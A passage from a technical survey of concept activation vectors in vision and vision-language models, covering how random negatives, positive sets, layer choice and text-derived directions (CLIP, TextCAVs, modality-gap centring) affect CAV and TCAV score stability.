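Two users with the same striped photographs can get different CAVs because they draw different random negatives from the same collection. Larger samples reduce this variation, but they don't reduce a confound, because it comes from the kind of images the user draws from.

In the stripes-and-grass example, random photographs average 0.2 for grass, which gives a mean-difference CAV of (1, 0.6). If grass has a variance of 1 from one photograph to the next, the average of 50 photographs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the CAV's second number typically falls between 0.46 and 0.74. With 5,000 photographs, it typically falls between 0.59 and 0.61. The larger sample makes the CAV highly repeatable, but the CAV still points 31 degrees away from the true direction.

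### What happens as the negatives grow

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how fast the random variation shrinks. They keep the $n$ positive images fixed and let the number of random negatives, $N$, grow without limit. This matches common practice, since a concept in Broden has about 50 images on average, while random images are almost free. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on long weight vectors. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV from $N$ negatives, then

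$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

In words, the CAV approaches a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$, and for large $N$ its error follows a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Ten times as many negatives cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The random images surround the average of the positive images, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
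2. The classifier's offset falls at a steady rate as the negatives come to outnumber the positives.
3. The CAV converges to some fixed vector.
4. Extreme activations are rare, which is always true if activations have an upper limit.

Because of the third assumption, the theorem describes the speed of convergence but does not prove that convergence occurs. The first assumption is hard to meet in a large layer, because surrounding a point in 100,352 dimensions requires at least 100,353 images. When this assumption is not met, the penalty still gives the classifier a single finite solution, but the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

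The proof also shows what the CAV converges to. Rearranging one of its equations gives

$$\beta_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\,(\bar{a}_+ - \tilde{a}_-)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\bar{a}_+$ is the average activation of the positive set and $\tilde{a}_-$ is a weighted average over the whole population of random images. An image with activation $a$ has the weight $e^{\beta_\infty \cdot a}$, so random images that score high along the CAV count for more. The limit is therefore a difference between two averages, and it depends on both the population of negatives and the particular positive images.

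If the random activations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_-$ and covariance $\Sigma_-$, the limit simplifies to

$$\beta_\infty = \left(\Sigma_- + \frac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}(\bar{a}_+ - \mu_-)$$

This has the same form as the ridge regression direction, so in the stripes-and-grass example with a covariance of 0.5, a user would not get (1, 0) even with unlimited random photographs.

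For the mean difference, the variance formula holds exactly at every sample size without any of the four assumptions. With the positives fixed, the CAV's total variance is the total variance of a single random activation divided by $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive a $1/N$ rate for support vector machines and concept activation regions.

### Measured variability

To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau computed CAVs for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" from Broden images, with random negatives from ImageNet. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, drawing the negatives for each from a pool of 1,000 images, and summed the variances of the CAV's entries. They repeated the procedure ten times.

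The main results come from two layers of a ResNet-50. GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave similar results, as did the image layers of two vision-language models, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. For each method, the researchers fitted a curve $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variability that would remain with unlimited negatives. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves for ResNet-50.

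| Method | Layer | Fitted curve | 10 negatives | 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | layer2 | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | layer3 | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Linear support vector machine | layer2 | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Linear support vector machine | layer3 | 2.12/N + 0.538 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Mean difference | layer2 | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
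| Mean difference | layer3 | 4.13/N + 0.000 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The mean difference follows the 1/$N$ rule closely, and logistic regression follows it fairly well. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the rule holds approximately for every method, but this overstates how well it fits the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software. Using thirty times as many negatives reduced its variability by only about a third. The remaining variability may come from randomness in the training procedure, or 300 negatives may be too few for the rule to apply.

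The mean difference also did better in an earlier simulation by Pahde and colleagues. They drew points from two round clouds in two dimensions and computed CAVs with different random seeds. The support vector machine's direction changed with the seed, while the mean difference consistently pointed in the right direction.

In a real layer, part of this noise is spatial. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for "striped" on the same positives and different random negatives, then mapped where in the image each CAV had its weight. Each CAV favoured different regions, and these differences evened out only when they averaged the maps over many CAVs. A user who trains a single CAV could easily mistake its spatial pattern for a fact about how the network represents stripes.

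A CAV can come out the same every time and still fail to detect the concept. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) therefore multiply the average cosine similarity between CAVs from repeated runs by the linear classifier's F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses images or raises false alarms. In tests on six convolutional networks, including object detectors, they found that combining activations into fewer dimensions can make CAVs more stable.

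### Why the scores can stay unstable

In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off as negatives were added, unlike the variance of the CAV itself. For logistic regression at the first of the two ResNet-50 layers, the fitted curve implies a standard deviation of 0.07 with 10 negatives and 0.04 with 300. If the variance had fallen as 1/$N$, the standard deviation with 300 negatives would have been 0.013.

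This happens because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. The sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient and the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/$N$. But if the sensitivity is close to zero, even a small fluctuation can change its sign. The table shows the chance of getting the wrong sign for three hypothetical images, assuming the sensitivity has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the image with zero sensitivity, which has no right sign, the table gives the chance of a negative sign.

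| Sensitivity along the limiting CAV | 10 negatives | 300 negatives | 3,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Using more images of the class doesn't necessarily make the score more stable, because every image is tested against the same CAV and the signs of their directional derivatives can flip together. If 10% of the images are borderline and have nearly the same gradient, each new CAV puts the score 0.05 above or below its average, however many images the class contains. If 100 borderline images out of 1,000 flipped independently, the standard deviation would be only 0.005.

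Wenkmann and Garreau argue that borderline images can keep the variance of the score from ever reaching zero. This requires images whose sensitivity along the limiting CAV is exactly zero. Images with sensitivity close to zero eventually settle, as the second row shows, so some of the plateaus seen with up to 300 negatives may be slow declines. In either case, the score still varies for a user with a few hundred negatives.

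### Two ways to spend the same images

The best use of a large supply of random images depends on what the user needs, and Wenkmann and Garreau make two recommendations:

- **For a stable direction**, for example to remove a bias from a network, use the mean difference and put as many negatives as possible into one CAV.
- **For a stable TCAV score**, split the negatives into several sets of modest size, compute a CAV and a score from each, and average the scores.

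The second recommendation follows from the fitted curves. If a single score has variance $a/N + b$, and a user divides $R$ images equally among $s$ runs, then $N = R/s$ and the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a s}{R} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

Splitting the images leaves the first term unchanged and shrinks the second. Based on the curve for the ResNet-50 layer above, a single run with 2,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.037, while the average of 20 runs with 100 images each would have one of about 0.009. In the researchers' test with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as the number of runs rose. The extra classifiers increase computing time by a factor of about 1.5 each time the number of runs doubles.

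The sets should not be too small, though, because noisy CAVs also shift the average score towards 0.5. Suppose that every image in a class has a sensitivity of 0.05 along the limiting CAV, so that the limiting TCAV score is 1. According to the table of signs, runs with 10 negatives would average 0.56 and runs with 300 would average 0.81. Averaging thousands of runs with 10 negatives would therefore give a stable score that made the concept look almost irrelevant.

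### The positives are a sample too

Repeated runs normally change the negatives but keep the same positives, so they can't show how much the CAV depends on the particular positive images. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by drawing positive sets of different sizes from a larger pool. In both ResNet-50 layers and in CLIP, larger positive sets made the direction and the sensitivities more stable, while the variance of the TCAV scores again fell less smoothly. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

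For the mean difference, the effect of both sets follows from the covariance formula of Schnoor and colleagues. Suppose that activations within each set have a total variance of 1 per image. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the CAV's total variance is

$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the variance is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Raising the number of negatives to 500 lowers it to 0.022, but adding more negatives can never bring it below 0.02. Adding another 50 positives to the 500 negatives would lower the variance to 0.012, a far larger reduction than another 5,000 negatives would give.

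Suppose also that the true averages of the two populations are 0.316 apart (a squared distance of 0.1) and that the noise is spread over many dimensions. The table then gives the approximate cosine similarity between two CAVs from repeated draws.

| Positives | Negatives | Total variance | Similarity, only negatives redrawn | Similarity, both sets redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
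| 50 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0.02 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In the second row, CAVs agree almost perfectly when only the negatives are redrawn, but 50 other striped photographs from the same source would give a CAV 35 degrees away. Measuring this variation requires resampling the positives as well, for instance by computing CAVs from random halves of the positive set. This still measures variation only within one source of images, and CAVs from different datasets can agree much less.

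### The same images at another layer

Keeping all the images fixed doesn't settle the TCAV score either, because the user still has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers could have the same effect on the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $a_1$ at the earlier layer into an activation $a_2$ at the later one. Two CAVs are consistent if, for every image,

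$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

For CAVs in two layers to be exactly consistent, a step along the first, $v_1$, must produce exactly the step along the second. This is always possible if $f$, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, is linear, but networks contain nonlinear operations. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron is at 2 for one image and −3 for another, adding 1 raises its output by 1 for the first image and doesn't change it for the second, so no single step at the later layer fits both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with each step along $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network.

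The researchers then measured the mismatch in practice, using steps about 1% as long as a typical activation. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs at different layers matched better than random ones. Some mismatch remained even when they optimised the second CAV to match the first as closely as possible. CAVs at different layers also seem to represent different aspects of a concept. Synthetic images made to score high along the CAV for "car" showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

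A mismatch between directions matters most when it reverses the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens with a layer-consistency score. If $q$ is the share of layers at which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, then

$$\text{consistency} = |2q - 1|$$

A value of 1 means that the concept favours the class in all the layers or in none, and 0 means that it does so in exactly half. With eight layers, a split of six against two gives 0.5.

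| Network and data | Combinations of concept and class | Average consistency | Even split | 0.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 5.5% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96 | 0.868 | 2.1% | 14% |

The ResNet-50 average corresponds to about seven and a half of eight layers agreeing. If each layer's result were a coin toss, the average would be 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But a user who tests only one layer cannot tell whether the others agree with it for a particular concept.

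The exceptions include the concept "cross" in the Elements network, which counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. The linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive effect on tigers and leopards at the last layer tested but no clear effect at earlier ones, although the classifiers for stripes were over 96% accurate throughout. In the skin-lesion network, a ruler seemed to favour a diagnosis of melanoma at one layer and to count against it at another. The accuracies at those two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so the researchers had no reason to trust one result more than the other.

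Pfau and colleagues also found that layers mostly agreed in GoogLeNet, where their own version of the score had the same sign at every layer for six of seven concepts. Like Nicolson and colleagues, they recommend testing several layers. Agreement across layers suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, but it may still depend on the images, as it did for the clinical concepts in the skin-lesion experiment.

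### Earlier attempts at stability

Researchers noticed the problem of random negatives well before anyone had a theory of it. In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni, Shah and colleagues measured recall, the share of concept images that the linear classifier finds, with 50 random seeds for the negatives. In one example, recall had a standard deviation of 20.85 percentage points.

The paper proposes two remedies. The first makes small adversarial changes to the concept images before training the classifier. The second adds a Gram–Schmidt step, which makes vectors perpendicular, to separate the concept from the random images more clearly. The paper is inconsistent about which worked better. The abstract says the Gram–Schmidt version reduced the standard deviation of recall to 6.4 points, but the results list 6.4 for the adversarial version alone and 12.88 for the version with the extra step. Either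 figure would be an improvement, but steadier recall doesn't show that the direction is steadier or closer to the concept.

The robust CAVs of Pfau and colleagues are ordinary logistic regression CAVs. The method differs in its larger step and its permutation test, which together cut the false positive rate for textures and great white sharks to 13% before correction for multiple tests and 0% after it.

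These changes make the scores more accurate but do not reduce variation in the direction itself. The method's score for a whole class still counts signs, so borderline images can flip it just as they flip a TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau's simpler remedies, more negatives and more runs, have the advantage that a user can predict roughly how much they will help.

### Retraining the network

A network retrained from another random seed may also represent a concept differently. This is harder to measure because the neurons of the two networks don't correspond. If we swap two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, the network gives the same outputs, but a CAV of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. The TCAV score stays the same because the gradient's entries swap too. A fair comparison between retrained networks would therefore use TCAV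 scores, or how each network's CAV ranks the same pictures.

*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) provides related evidence using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a list of directions and describe each activation as a combination of a few of them. The researchers trained five autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations from SigLIP2, a vision-language model, each with a list of 4,096 directions. The most important directions were almost identical across the five and changed little when the researchers altered the mixture of images and text. A method can therefore recover the same main directions from one network repeatedly. Because SigLIP2 stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether a second SigLIP2, trained from a different seed, would contain them.

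## Concepts specified in words

Words help determine a CAV even when all its examples are photographs. Someone has to decide what "striped" means before anyone can label an image as striped, and a search for striped things returns whatever other people have described that way. Vision-language models can also produce a direction from the word alone.

### The definition behind the labels

An annotator who labels photographs as striped has to decide whether tartan counts, since its stripes cross. Tartan goes in the positive set if "striped" means "any pattern with stripes", but it can go in the negative set if the definition is "parallel lines that do not cross".

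Suppose a layer has one axis for stripes and one for crossing lines. Plain stripes are at (1, 0), tartan is at (1, 1) and unpatterned things are at (0, 0). Under the broad definition, half the positives are tartan and the negatives are unpatterned, so the mean-difference CAV is (1, 0.5). Under the narrow definition, the positives are all plain stripes and, say, a fifth of the negatives are tartan, so the CAV is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.2) = (0.8, −0.2). The two CAVs are 41 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. If the model's score for the class "kilt" rises only with crossing lines, the class's TCAV score is 1 with the first CAV and 0 with the second, yet both users would report a result for "striped".

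Rules for selecting images can also change a concept's definition. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) took its positive examples only from Broden images that contain a single labelled concept. This reduced the collection from 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts to 17,746 images and 468 concepts. The rule removes many accompanying features, such as the street in front of a building, but it also narrows "building" to buildings photographed without any other labelled thing.

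Labels can also differ in how general they are. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, give the example of a photograph of a labrador, which may be captioned as a labrador, a dog or an animal. If each image has only one label, a user who picks negatives from images not labelled "dog" may include many labradors. Because these mistaken negatives are all the same breed, they turn the mean-difference CAV away from whatever distinguishes labradors, as well as shortening it.

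### From a query to a set of images

When a user finds example images with a search query, whoever described the images defines the concept. *Knowledge graphs*, databases of things and the relations between them, give the user more control. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool in which the user first chooses the intended sense of a word. For "house", the choices include a building, a television drama, a kind of dance music and the US House of Representatives. The user then looks at example images and can move up to a broader concept ("building") or down to a narrower one ("cottage").

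Each choice corresponds to an identifier in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The tool collects the images on Wikimedia Commons that contributors have linked to that identifier or to any of its instances and subclasses. A random sample from a broad concept therefore comes mostly from the subclasses with the most photographs. The search for "sport" found 22,558 images and the search for "gymnastics" found 183, so a sample of 200 sport images would contain about two of gymnastics.

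Tětková and colleagues tested stability by redrawing the random negatives ten times for "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle". The average cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs was 0.71 to 0.75 in one image model (data2vec) and 0.62 to 0.67 in another (a vision transformer). Accuracy was fairly low and unstable with 30 or 50 training images and stabilized above 200. The researchers regard the CAVs as robust, but redrawing the negatives doesn't test whether another query would have produced different CAVs.

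Comparing narrower concepts shows more about how the choice of words matters. In data2vec, the CAVs for two kinds of motor vehicle had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for two kinds of fruit, 0.22 for two sports and 0.09 for unrelated concepts. Two users who illustrate "sport" with different sports could therefore get very different directions. Some of the difference is sampling noise, since even CAVs for the same concept reach a similarity of only about 0.7.

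The wording of a prompt for an image generator can also add confounds. For objects, Astolfi and colleagues asked for a realistic photo of the thing "in its natural setting", which can add the scenery that usually accompanies it. For textures, they asked for close-ups and encouraged colourful surfaces. If the negatives are less colourful, colour may become part of the CAV for a texture such as "woven".

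The same words can also produce different pictures in different generators. For "chequered", the CAV from GPT-Image-1's pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the CAV from real photographs, while the one from Flux's pictures had only 0.22. For "pen", Flux's CAV was the closer one, at 0.60 compared with 0.31 for GPT-Image-1. The prompts were the same, so these differences come from how each generator turns them into pictures. The experiment did not compare different wordings.

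The language of a query could also matter. Searching for "breakfast" in English and in Japanese would probably return different food, and annotators from different cultures might disagree about which pictures show a breakfast. None of these experiments varied the query language or the annotators' culture, so they don't show how much either would change a CAV.

Wikidata would be convenient for such a test because one identifier can stand for a concept in several languages. Researchers could search for images using each language's label, build a CAV from each set with the same negatives, and compare the results with CAVs from repeated searches in a single language. Without that comparison, they could easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of language. Searching by identifier would remove the influence of the query's language, but the results would still depend on which images people had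 linked to the identifier.

### CLIP's shared space

CLIP is a vision-language model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for images and text. Training on images and their captions gives matching pairs a higher cosine similarity than mismatched pairs. The embedding of "a photo of something striped" can therefore serve as a concept direction, along which images that show stripes should score higher than images that don't.

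This direction has no explicit negative set, but training provides something similar. Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed and only the text embeddings change. With a linear version of the training objective, the best text embedding for a concept points from the mean embedding of all images towards the mean embedding of the images captioned with that concept. It is in effect a mean-difference CAV, with the captioned images as positives and all images as negatives.

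If this also holds in real models, text-derived directions inherit confounds from the captions. For example, if photographs captioned "horse" usually include a pasture, the embedding of "horse" should point partly towards pastures. However, the simplified model places every word independently, which real text encoders can't do, and the proof for CLIP's actual objective requires strong regularisation. In simulations with weaker regularisation, the images' arrangement still carried over to the text.

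### From text to a direction in another network

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so using CLIP's words with it requires some connection between the two networks. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map is often enough. Their method, Text-to-Concept, has three steps:

1. Run the ImageNet training images through both the classifier and CLIP, and fit a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict CLIP's embedding of an image from the classifier's activation.
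2. Insert the concept into a set of templates, such as "a photo of {}", and average CLIP's embeddings of the resulting texts. Call the average $t$.
3. Map the activation of a new image into CLIP's space and compute its cosine similarity with $t$.

The classifier's own activation space also contains a direction for the text. For an activation $a$, the dot product in the third step is

$$t \cdot (W^\top a + b) = (Wt) \cdot a + t \cdot b$$

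so $Wt$ plays the part of the CAV. (The cosine similarity also divides by the length of the mapped activation, which varies from image to image.) Training uses no labels for the concept, and nothing is subtracted from $t$, so there is no negative set.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-50 on RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 labelled attributes. The average AUC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. A concept bottleneck model built on the text-derived scores recognised the classes with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the true attribute labels. Most models recognised digits little better than chance, perhaps because digits are of little use for classifying ImageNet. These tests of how well the scores sort images do not measure how close the directions are to image-derived CAVs.

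*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) maps text in the opposite direction because TCAV needs a vector in the classifier's space. It trains two linear maps, $h$ from CLIP to the classifier and $g$ from the classifier back to CLIP. For images, each map is trained to reproduce the other network's representation. The classifier has no activation for a sentence, so for text a cycle loss keeps $g(h(t))$ close to $t$, the text's CLIP embedding. The CAV is $h(t)$, again with no baseline subtracted.

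These CAVs are applied at the penultimate layer, where the gradient of a class score is the same for every image, so once the maps are trained, a user can rank thousands of phrases for a class without any images. For "bullfrog" in a ResNet-50, the top phrases included "green frog" and "western toad".

A more demanding test used chest X-rays, with training data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on this data could therefore use the devices as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis. The researchers ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by the network's sensitivity to them. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 concerned support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on all the data. Only 4% concerned atelectasis itself, compared with 56% for the network trained on all the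 data.

Nicolson and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves, so this is good evidence that text-derived CAVs can expose a strong shortcut. It is weaker evidence about any single direction. Even in the ordinary network, almost half of the top sentences for atelectasis were irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether the network, the map or noise in the gradients caused this. They did not compare TextCAVs with CAVs built from images.

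Huang and colleagues train language-guided CAVs without mapping between CLIP's space and the classifier's. They use CLIP to score a large pool of images against the text, and keep the 500 highest-scoring and the 500 lowest-scoring images. They then train a vector in the classifier's space so that its cosine similarity with each image's activation matches CLIP's score for that image. The low-scoring images act as the negative set, but each has its own target score instead of a shared "no" label.

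CLIP's scores must first be rescaled, because cosine similarities in the two networks have different averages and spreads. The table shows how accurately the CAVs sorted new images from Broden. The full method also averages several prompts and gives more weight to pool images that are about equally similar to all the labelled positives.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
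| Image-derived CAV | 68.9% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% | 72.4% | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Language-guided, not rescaled | 67.2% | 67.5% | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| Language-guided, rescaled | 74.9% | 74.2% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Language-guided, full method | 77.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

The image-derived CAVs were trained on only 10 positive and 10 negative images, and the language-guided CAVs used the same 20 images plus CLIP's scores. The comparison therefore shows that words help when labelled images are scarce, but not that they can replace a large, well-chosen probe dataset.

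Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the gradients of classes with a similar name. In ResNet-18, it was about four times as high for the full method as for image-derived CAVs. But a CAV can also score well by picking up features that accompany the concept in a class, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the direction is purer.

### The offset between images and text

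CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. Tokas and colleagues describe each embedding as the centre of its own region plus a part specific to the concept:

$$\text{image} = \mu_{\text{img}} + v, \qquad \text{text} = \mu_{\text{text}} + v$$

In this idealised picture, a photograph of a dog and the text "an image of a dog" have the same $v$, but their embeddings still differ because the centres do. This difference between the centres is often called the *modality gap*. It is usually removed by mean-centring, which subtracts the average text embedding from every text embedding and the average image embedding from every image embedding. As *TextME* (2026) points out, the averages don't require matching pairs, so any large collections of images and texts can be used.

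Whether the offset matters depends on the use. Tokas and colleagues subtract only the text average. The dot product of an image with the centred concept $v_c$ is then

$$(\mu_{\text{img}} + v) \cdot v_c = \mu_{\text{img}} \cdot v_c + v \cdot v_c$$

The first term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images score highest for a concept, but it can change whether a score is above zero. Because the term differs between concepts, their scores are hard to compare.

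TextCAVs have a similar problem. Write the linear map as $h(t) = Ht + c$ and the gradient of the class score as $\gamma$. Substituting $\mu_{\text{text}} + v_c$ for the text gives

$$\gamma \cdot h(t) = \gamma \cdot Hv_c + \gamma \cdot (H\mu_{\text{text}} + c)$$

The last term is the same for every concept, so skipping centring does not change the ranking of phrases for a class, provided that the vectors keep their original lengths. It can, however, change the signs of the sensitivities. If the concept-specific parts for "striped" and "dotted" are 0.3 and −0.1 and the shared term is −0.5, the sensitivities are −0.2 and −0.6. The order is still correct, but both TCAV scores are 0, even though stripes favour the class.

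In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction, or whose removal changes it. They average the embeddings of several captions for each concept, centre the image and text embeddings by subtracting averages, and use linear maps to connect CLIP with a ResNet18 and a VGG19. Their explanations mark each concept as positive or negative according to the sign of its score, so the averages subtracted in centring help determine those marks.

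Centring doesn't remove every difference between images and text. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports two measures of the gap in six CLIP-type models. Centring reduced the difference between the means from 0.93 to 0.40 on average, but the second measure fell only from 0.76 to 0.66. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also adjusts the standard deviation in each dimension, because centring leaves the spreads of the two groups unequal.

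The practical effect of centring also varies. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), with prompts tailored to each dataset, the change in CLIP's classification accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points on flower images to a gain of 4.1 on satellite images. With a generic prompt, the gain on satellite images reached 15.3 points. These figures describe the model's outputs and don't show whether centring makes a concept's direction represent the concept more accurately.

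### Choosing what to subtract from a word

The average text embedding depends on which texts go into it. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean embedding of 100 words, ranging from concrete objects such as "gondola" to abstractions such as "knowledge". *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses the mean embedding of the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of captions. These baselines serve the same purpose as a negative set of images, so changing them changes the concept's direction.

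Suppose text embeddings had three axes: stripes, patterns in general, and whatever all short texts have in common. The embedding of "striped" might then be (1, 1, 2), while a pure stripes direction would be (1, 0, 0).

| Text subtracted | Its embedding | Direction for "striped" | Cosine similarity with pure stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | (1, 1, 2) | 0.41 |
| Mean of general words | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
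| Mean of other patterns ("dotted", "zigzagged") | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| "Not striped", with the "not" mostly ignored | (0.9, 1.1, 2) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.71 |

Subtracting general words from "striped" removes what all texts share but leaves "patterned" in the direction. Subtracting other pattern words removes that too. If the score for the class "quilt" rises with any pattern, the direction built with general words gives a positive sensitivity and the one built with pattern words gives zero. Both results are correct, but the first measures sensitivity to striped things compared with things in general, and the second to stripes compared with other patterns.

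The last row shows what can happen when the text encoder gives a phrase and its negation almost the same embedding. Subtracting one from the other leaves only a small accidental difference. The resulting direction is perpendicular to the direction from general words, although both have the same cosine similarity with pure stripes.

Subtracting a concept's true opposite works better. For each of their concepts, Zeng and colleagues subtract sentences such as "a person is sad" from sentences such as "a person is happy". This cancels the sentence structure and the person, just as subtraction cancels the subject and background in their edited images. The resulting direction is relative, so it can't separate the effect of happiness from that of sadness. Many concepts, including "striped", also have no obvious opposite.

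### Agreement between words and pictures

The most direct test would be to build one CAV from words and another from images in the same classifier, then compute their cosine similarity. Most of the recent evidence comes from models that process both text and images, and much of it concerns their outputs.

Zeng and colleagues computed one direction for each concept from text and another from images, then used each to steer both text and image generation. In the generator UniAR, text-derived directions had on average 84% of the effect of image-derived ones on images, while image-derived directions had 74% of the effect of text-derived ones on text.

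In the other two generators, text-derived directions changed pictures more successfully than image-derived ones, by 10% and 20% on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak image-derived directions, so it doesn't indicate unusually good agreement between the two. Emotion transferred well both ways. Size transferred from text to pictures but only poorly from pictures to text, and left-right position mostly failed to transfer.

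These percentages measure outputs, as scored by another AI model. Two directions can have similar effects without being parallel, since each may combine the concept with different additional features. Zeng and colleagues also compared the directions themselves and found that, for many concepts, the text-derived and image-derived directions were similar despite the offset between text and images. The more similar the two directions were, the better they transferred.

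Wybitul and colleagues tested whether a direction computed from a word contains visual information, using seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. They gradually altered a grey image until its activation pointed the same way as the word's direction. If another model, GPT-5, recognised the concept in the finished image, the direction must have contained visual information about it. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations.

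GPT-5 was given the category in these tests, and without it only the animals were reliably recognisable. A failure may just mean the search for an image went wrong, so the method gives a lower limit on agreement. It also doesn't show what else the direction contains, since a picture can be recognisable as a zebra even if the direction for "zebra" includes grass.

Researchers can also start from the images and look for matching words. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) uses CLIP to match CAVs with words from a list of 20,000. It found fitting words for CAVs that represented the classes of two simple image datasets. Moayeri and colleagues translated the weight vectors of ImageNet classes into single words, and people judged 92% to 95% of the words relevant to pictures of the class. But both tests used classes, which are an easy case because the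 networks were trained to separate them.

### Paraphrase, negation and the language of the prompt

Two phrases that people treat as synonyms can give different results. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, used software to outline the people in 263 photographs, then had CLIP choose the outline that best matched a phrase. "A person" and "a human" led to different choices in 17% of the photographs, although their text embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

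"A person" and "a human" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, but even "people" and "a boy with a hat" reached 0.78. Much of this similarity may come from what the embeddings of all texts have in common. If this shared part accounted for the whole 0.78, the remaining similarity between "a person" and "a human" would be (0.94 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.73. Centring the embeddings, which removes the shared part, would then increase the angle between them from 20 to 43 degrees. The shared part is probably smaller than 0.78, because "people" and "a boy with a hat" both describe people. Even so, measurements of paraphrase should use centred embeddings.

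The choices of outline are outputs that exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change in the scores can put a different person first. The similarity of the phrases explained only 34% of the variation in how often the choices disagreed.

Averaging prompts is the standard way to reduce this sensitivity. If each prompt's embedding is scaled to length 1, averaging the prompts' scores is the same as scoring with their average embedding. In some of Deka and colleagues' photographs, averaging moved the choice from a person to a nondescript region, but their six phrases differed in meaning, including "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". The templates in Text-to-Concept change only the words around the concept, so averaging them should do less harm.

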